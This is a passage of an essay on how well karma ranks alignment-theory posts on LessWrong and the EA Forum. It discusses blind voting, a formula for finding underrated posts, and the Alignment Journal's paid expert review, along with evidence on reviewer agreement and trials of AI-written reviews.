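In *LessWrong anti-kibitzer*, an early user named Marcello introduced a browser script that hid authors' names and scores so that neither could influence a reader's vote. Marcello soon found that some comments that sounded like Yudkowsky's were by other people, and that users Marcello had too quickly dismissed as trolls had made good arguments. The old LessWrong later built the tool into its settings. GreaterWrong also has such a tool, and Marcello wrote a new script for the rebuilt LessWrong.

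An optional tool only protects the votes of people who choose to use it. One commenter therefore proposed that LessWrong offer to hide names and scores until a user had voted, and count a vote at half strength if the user left the names and scores visible or changed the vote after seeing them. Several people found this annoying. One often changed votes after thinking longer, so the rule would have halved the weight of many of their most careful votes. Another wanted to see names because one author made very good points but sometimes skipped over serious difficulties, so that author's writing needed to be read differently.

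*Modesty and diversity* advises people to read, vote and comment without seeing names or scores, then reveal them and use them to form an overall opinion. This is a good compromise because readers can still take an author's track record into account without adding it to the karma score, where the next reader would count it a second time.

Hiding scores would by itself reduce herding, and Reddit temporarily hides the scores of recent contributions. An EA Forum user suggested that the forum do the same for one, two or seven days. But people who vote to move a post towards the total they think it deserves couldn't do so during that time. The order of the comments would also roughly reveal their scores, unless the site shuffled them.

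Two easy tests could show how much authors' names matter. *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* suggests that authors publish some posts anonymously and compare the votes with those on their signed posts. This comparison could mislead because anonymity itself attracts attention. One EA Forum user, who clicks on anonymous posts out of curiosity about why the author is hiding, wanted the staff to hide names from a random group of readers and compare the clicks and karma. Nobody appears to have run either test.

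Blind voting would let an unknown theorist compete more fairly with a famous one, provided specialists didn't recognise the famous one's notation. It wouldn't bring either of them more readers who are qualified to judge the work. Many people who can't check a proof rely on the author's name or the current score, and without these they might not vote. Mathematical posts could then get even less karma, though each remaining vote would be better evidence of the quality of the mathematics.

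### Searching for underrated posts

Another way to correct karma is to look for good posts it has missed. At the end of 2022, the EA Forum showed users the posts they had upvoted that year and let them mark some as "most valuable". A staff member then listed the most underrated posts, using this formula:

underrated score = number of "most valuable" marks ÷ karma^1.5

Only posts with at least two marks qualified. The staff member chose the exponent of 1.5 by personal judgement, after finding that dividing by karma alone barely changed the list and dividing by its square penalised popular posts too heavily.

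In an invented example, a theorem has 40 karma and 3 marks, and an essay has 200 karma and 15 marks, so both have the same number of marks per point of karma. The theorem scores 3 ÷ 253, or about 0.012, and the essay scores 15 ÷ 2,828, or about 0.005. By the formula, the theorem is more than twice as underrated, and the essay would need 34 marks to overtake it.

The theorem's score is also much less reliable than the essay's. If the number of marks varies at random around an average of 3, the theorem has a 20 percent chance of getting fewer than two, which would keep it off the list. It has an 18 percent chance of getting five or more, which would raise its score to at least 0.020. One mark more or less changes the essay's score by only 7 percent.

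Posts with very little karma can climb the list even more easily. A hypothetical post with 10 karma and 2 marks scores 0.063, and the essay would need 179 marks to match it. Two friends of the author could put such a post at the top. A long list of obscure posts will always include some lucky ones, so the formula is better for choosing what to read next than for measuring quality.

The forum also showed users their upvoted posts in order of karma, so popular posts may have received extra marks because people saw them first. Relatively few people marked anything, and the staff member doubted that they had been careful or thorough. This kind of search could still help agent foundations, where two specialists who valued a neglected post would be enough to bring it to others' attention.

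### What would better ranking be worth?

In *Improving Karma*, Young estimated the value of better ranking on the EA Forum at a median of about $8 million, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $250 million. He thought building an alternative ranking would cost about $200,000 a year, for half of a developer's time and a little over half of a project manager's.

The benefits in Young's model come from people who write outside their own field and improve decisions about charitable spending. His example was Nuño Sempere's critique of a funder that had spent $200 million on criminal justice reform. Young guessed that the funder would have spent between $1 million and $30 million less if Sempere had written the critique two years earlier. The model multiplies the number of people in the movement by the share who write such posts, the chance that a post arrives in time,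 and the post's value.

A commenter found a fault in Young's model. Young had entered the money at stake as a range from 0 to $30 million, which the modelling software treated as a bell curve with a median of $15 million. If the range starts at $1, the software uses a skewed curve with a median of about $5,500. With this change, the commenter got a mean of $8 million and about a 50 percent chance of almost no effect. Young agreed to change the model. The commenter also thought it would be better to go through the forum's top posts and count how often one had led to something valuable.

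A bigger problem is that Young's code assumes better ranking will persuade a fraction of all the people who don't write outside their field to start doing so. With typical values from his ranges, the share who do rises from about 0.5 percent to nearly 3 percent. There is no evidence that changing the order of posts would make people six times as likely to write outside their field, and Young warned that the result was very sensitive to this effect. His estimate is a reason to run a cheap trial, but it doesn't indicate how valuable better rankings would be for alignment theory.

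### Should karma serve the general reader?

Some people would reject these corrections because they think karma should guide general readers, who get more from an accessible post than from a better one on a niche subject. Young replied that a site should try to offer people what they will look back on as valuable.

Young's reply is convincing because it doesn't require general readers to adopt specialists' tastes. A reader may enjoy an argument about fonts tonight and wish next month they had read something else. The reader's later opinion is better evidence of what the site should have shown them, though it is harder to collect.

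But even a perfect forecast of general readers' later opinions would rank an infra-Bayesian proof near the bottom, and that ranking would be right for those readers. Theorists would therefore do better with a second ranking, based on what other theorists value later, than with a compromise between the two audiences. If no other theorist has read the post, no ranking can supply a theorist's opinion of it, and the site would have to find someone to read it, perhaps by paying them.

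## Can assigned expert review do what votes cannot?

Assigned review can get a hard paper read by a qualified person who would not have chosen it. Voters choose what to open, so a difficult theorem may get no informed votes. An editor can ask a specialist to read it regardless of its karma. But the specialist can refuse, and alignment theory has few specialists. A new journal is trying to persuade them to review by offering money and public credit.

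### The Alignment Journal

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the journal in March 2026. In *An Alignment Journal*, they call reviewers' attention the scarce resource and say they will start with foundational research, such as the theory of agents and formal safety proofs. The journal took papers by invitation at first, then opened submissions to everyone on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*).

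That day, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones, and the journal doesn't appear to have published any since. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two of the three were reviewing a survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The other three papers, which all prove theorems, needed six reviewers and had one. The papers may have been posted only days earlier, and four is a very small sample, but the pattern resembles voting on the forums. The journal invites researchers to nominate themselves for papers that interest them, which finds keen reviewers but gives them some of the freedom voters have to choose what they assess. Editors will have to ask people to fill the remaining places.

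Eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, decide what the Alignment Journal accepts. Its published criteria require a paper to be correct, to add to a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and to be the most valuable thing to read now "for at least some alignment researchers". The last test is very different from karma, because a theorem that only a handful of researchers need can pass it. Papers don't have to be strictly novel, and the editors say they want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work.

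With rare exceptions, the journal reviews only work that is already on a preprint server such as arXiv, and its editors reject research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A theory that exists only as a series of LessWrong posts must therefore be rewritten as a paper before a reviewer will see it.

### What a reviewer can tell a reader

Each accepted paper will come with a short account by one of its reviewers, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract". It should cover who the paper is for, what it contributes and its caveats. The founders tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and the Alignment Journal reprints three of the resulting accounts.

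One review concerns a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski proves that under certain conditions such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the more significant contribution might be Demski's definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that can punish an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also pointed out that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for choosing between them.

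An anonymous reviewer described another paper, on neural networks with random weights, as a fairly straightforward extension of known results but still useful, a judgement that karma can't convey.

These accounts have limits as public criticism. The instructions asked reviewers to describe specific weaknesses and leave out any overall verdict. Authors who can't get the wording changed may withdraw the paper, and then nothing appears. Rejected papers don't get an abstract either, so readers can't learn from the journal what is wrong with a popular but mistaken post.

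### Paying for attention

As a starting point, the founders suggested paying $100 per review plus $20 a page, doubling this for an excellent review, and adding $100 for each week the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. Writing the abstract would earn another $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. They expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper, which seems reasonable next to their estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

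The suggested rates suit reviews of essays better than reviews of theoretical papers. They are based on length, so a reviewer would get $300 for ten pages of dense proofs and $900 for a 40-page discussion. They also exclude appendices, where theorists often put their longest proofs. The bonus for excellence could offset some of this, and the founders expect to adjust the rates, but a reviewer needs to know before spending a week checking an appendix that they will be paid for it.

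The ODYSSEY trial cost about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors afterwards. The founders suspect they should pay for the whole conversation, though they couldn't separate the effect of money from that of the conference's deadlines. They hadn't yet sent the payments or asked the reviewers for their views on them.

### Reviewing forum posts in 2021

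Three researchers had already tried to bring assigned review to the forum itself. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (February 2021), adamShimi announced that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review Alignment Forum posts in depth and try to learn what a good review looks like. They hoped to write guidelines for an official review process. The LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

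Authors were keen to have their posts reviewed. John Wentworth offered five of his own for people to try to refute. He thought the forum was right to tolerate half-formed ideas by default, but wanted authors to be able to ask for harsher criticism once they were confident. Others offered posts that had received little or no feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested reviewing the posts with the most karma, since mistakes in those would mislead the most people. That is a sensible way to protect readers, but it would not get feedback to the posts that lacked it.

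The team first reviewed Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which imagines what AI developers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times more computing power. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Ajeya Cotra had forecast a 50 percent chance that this would be enough to build AI that transforms the world. Kokotajlo thought the chance was higher. He calculated that raising it to 80 percent, with the rest of Cotra's model unchanged, would move the median date for such AI to the late 2030s.

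The reviewers objected that this mattered only if computing power could plausibly grow a trillionfold soon. In the comments on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. He argued that if a trillionfold increase would almost certainly be enough, a millionfold increase was more likely to be enough than people thought. One reviewer reread the post and realized he had misread a key phrase, taking "by" a certain amount of computing to mean "at" that amount. He kept a narrower objection, that a way to make something for a trillion dollars is no evidence that anyone could make it for a million.

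A commenter then made the objection more precise with a game. Suppose you toss two coins and score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if only the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If you learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and the chances of scoring 1 or 2 become 50 percent each, because the second coin doesn't affect whether you score 1. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67 and 33 percent. In the same way, ruling out the need for more than a trillionfold increase doesn't have to make every smaller increase proportionally more likely. Kokotajlo said this made a fair amount of sense, but he still thought his argument raised the chances of the smaller increases.

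Three careful readers misread a central premise, and the correction led to a better argument than either side had started with. A vote could not have produced the correction or the better argument. In a later comment on *Highlights and prizes from the 2021 review phase*, Kokotajlo admitted that he had relied on readers knowing Cotra's model, which is the kind of assumption an author needs a reviewer to notice.

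Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, of Demski's "Learning Normativity", a post about how a machine could learn norms from people when it can't fully trust any of their feedback. Perret objected that Demski's main example, learning a language, doesn't fit well because there is no single correct usage for a learner to approach. He also thought the technical section at the end belonged in a separate post. Much more of the review is about the language example than about the technical section, so even an assigned reviewer may spend most of their time on the readable part.

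No third review seems to have followed. The team doesn't appear to have explained why it stopped or how long each review took.

### Would reviewers catch the mistakes?

Rohin Shah doubted that a formal review process would help. In the comments on *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, he agreed that much alignment work was conceptually confused, but said reviewers could fix that only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, when the useful part of a review is usually the detail. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed, but still didn't expect them to catch much.

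He already gave authors detailed private comments. He guessed that public reviews would take about ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. The journal's plan avoids some of that extra work by keeping the discussion confidential and asking one reviewer to write a few public paragraphs at the end.

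Another participant thought researchers ask for too little criticism, because comments from people who don't share their assumptions are uncomfortable to receive and hard to use. This person had been considering a well-funded journal that would pay for thorough reviews and return the first ones within two weeks; elsewhere, four months counted as good. Others had proposed similar journals, but none had started.

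### How often do reviewers agree?

Conference review is much less consistent than its reputation suggests. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions, and they disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. They would have disagreed on 35 percent if each had accepted papers at random at a rate of 22.5 percent, which was roughly the real acceptance rate. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23 percent. In both years, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

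If the committees' opinions followed bell curves, these figures would correspond to a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.6 between committees. Karma's correlation with the first Annual Review was only a little lower, though many of the same people voted in both. Noise is therefore a reason to distrust a single acceptance decision as well as karma.

The journal's decisions will probably be noisy too, because each paper gets two or three reviewers and the field disagrees about basic definitions. Better matching of reviewers to papers might help, but there are no results yet. Noise should affect the reviewer's written account less than the decision, because a reader can check a stated caveat against the paper. The rule about preprints also makes authors' names easy to find, so reviewers could favour prominent authors, as they favoured a Nobel laureate in the finance journal experiment.

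### Reviews by AI

AI systems can review papers for far less money, and there are published results from several trials, though none on alignment theory. The Alignment Journal collected these results while planning its own tools. The largest trial was at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that went to full review received one AI review without a score. The reviews cost under a dollar each and took less than a day in total.

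In 5,834 survey responses, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. On a scale from −2 to +2, the AI reviews' biggest lead was 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. They scored lower than the human reviews on keeping minor problems in proportion and on avoiding technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was that they judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review changed their evaluation. The respondents chose to take part, and authors were more enthusiastic than the people running the reviews.

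In agent foundations, an AI reviewer could usefully check for invalid steps in proofs that few voters will read, leaving a specialist more time to judge whether the definitions describe a real agent. The models in the trial are out of date, so current ones should be better at finding errors.

AI can also improve what human reviewers write. At ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague or mistaken comments and sent the reviewers private suggestions. Of the reviewers who received them, 27 percent revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared AI ratings with human ones on a few dozen papers. The best models agreed with the human evaluators about as well as the humans agreed with each other,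 but human evaluators often disagree, and the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from so few papers.

The journal plans to use AI to find possible reviewers and to flag mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm. Reviewers would see a full AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer them. The journal hasn't published results from any of these tools. One commercial service charges $30 to $50 per report, so checking all eleven infra-Bayesian posts that contain only proofs would cost at most $550, less than the $600 human review described above. Nobody appears to have tried AI review on forum posts.

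### How the journal could fail

MacKinlay and Riedel wrote in their announcement that the project might become a "status-chasing bottleneck", make good research harder to find, or waste researchers' time. They also worried about getting in the way of other projects.

Their later plans describe more specific risks. Reviewers might argue with editors over whose review was excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews pay better. Editors might reward their friends. Outsiders could see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and some government employees and foreign students can't accept them. An anonymous reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. Because the journal lists papers publicly while they are under review, readers can work out which ones were never published, which may deter authors.

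Prizes could recreate the problem with the Alignment Forum mark. The founders want a modest bar for acceptance and awards for the best papers. They concede that most of the prestige would then come from the awards process, which is harder to inspect or appeal. In a small field, the editors will also know many of the authors. Kosoy, for example, is among the people best qualified to judge a paper on infra-Bayesianism and most likely to have written it. Members of a separate advisory board can hear complaints against editors.

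The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided most of the journal's first-year funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplemented it. The founders acknowledged that funders would influence how the journal develops. The senior editors have the final say on individual papers, but funders still have influence because they can decline to pay for a second year.

The founders promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community responds well. They don't appear to have released any of these figures yet, which is understandable with four papers under review. But a journal could do well on all three measures and still accept the wrong papers. It could test how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper by sending ten submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did on a larger scale. This would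 cost about $30,000 extra at the planned rates and give a rough first estimate.
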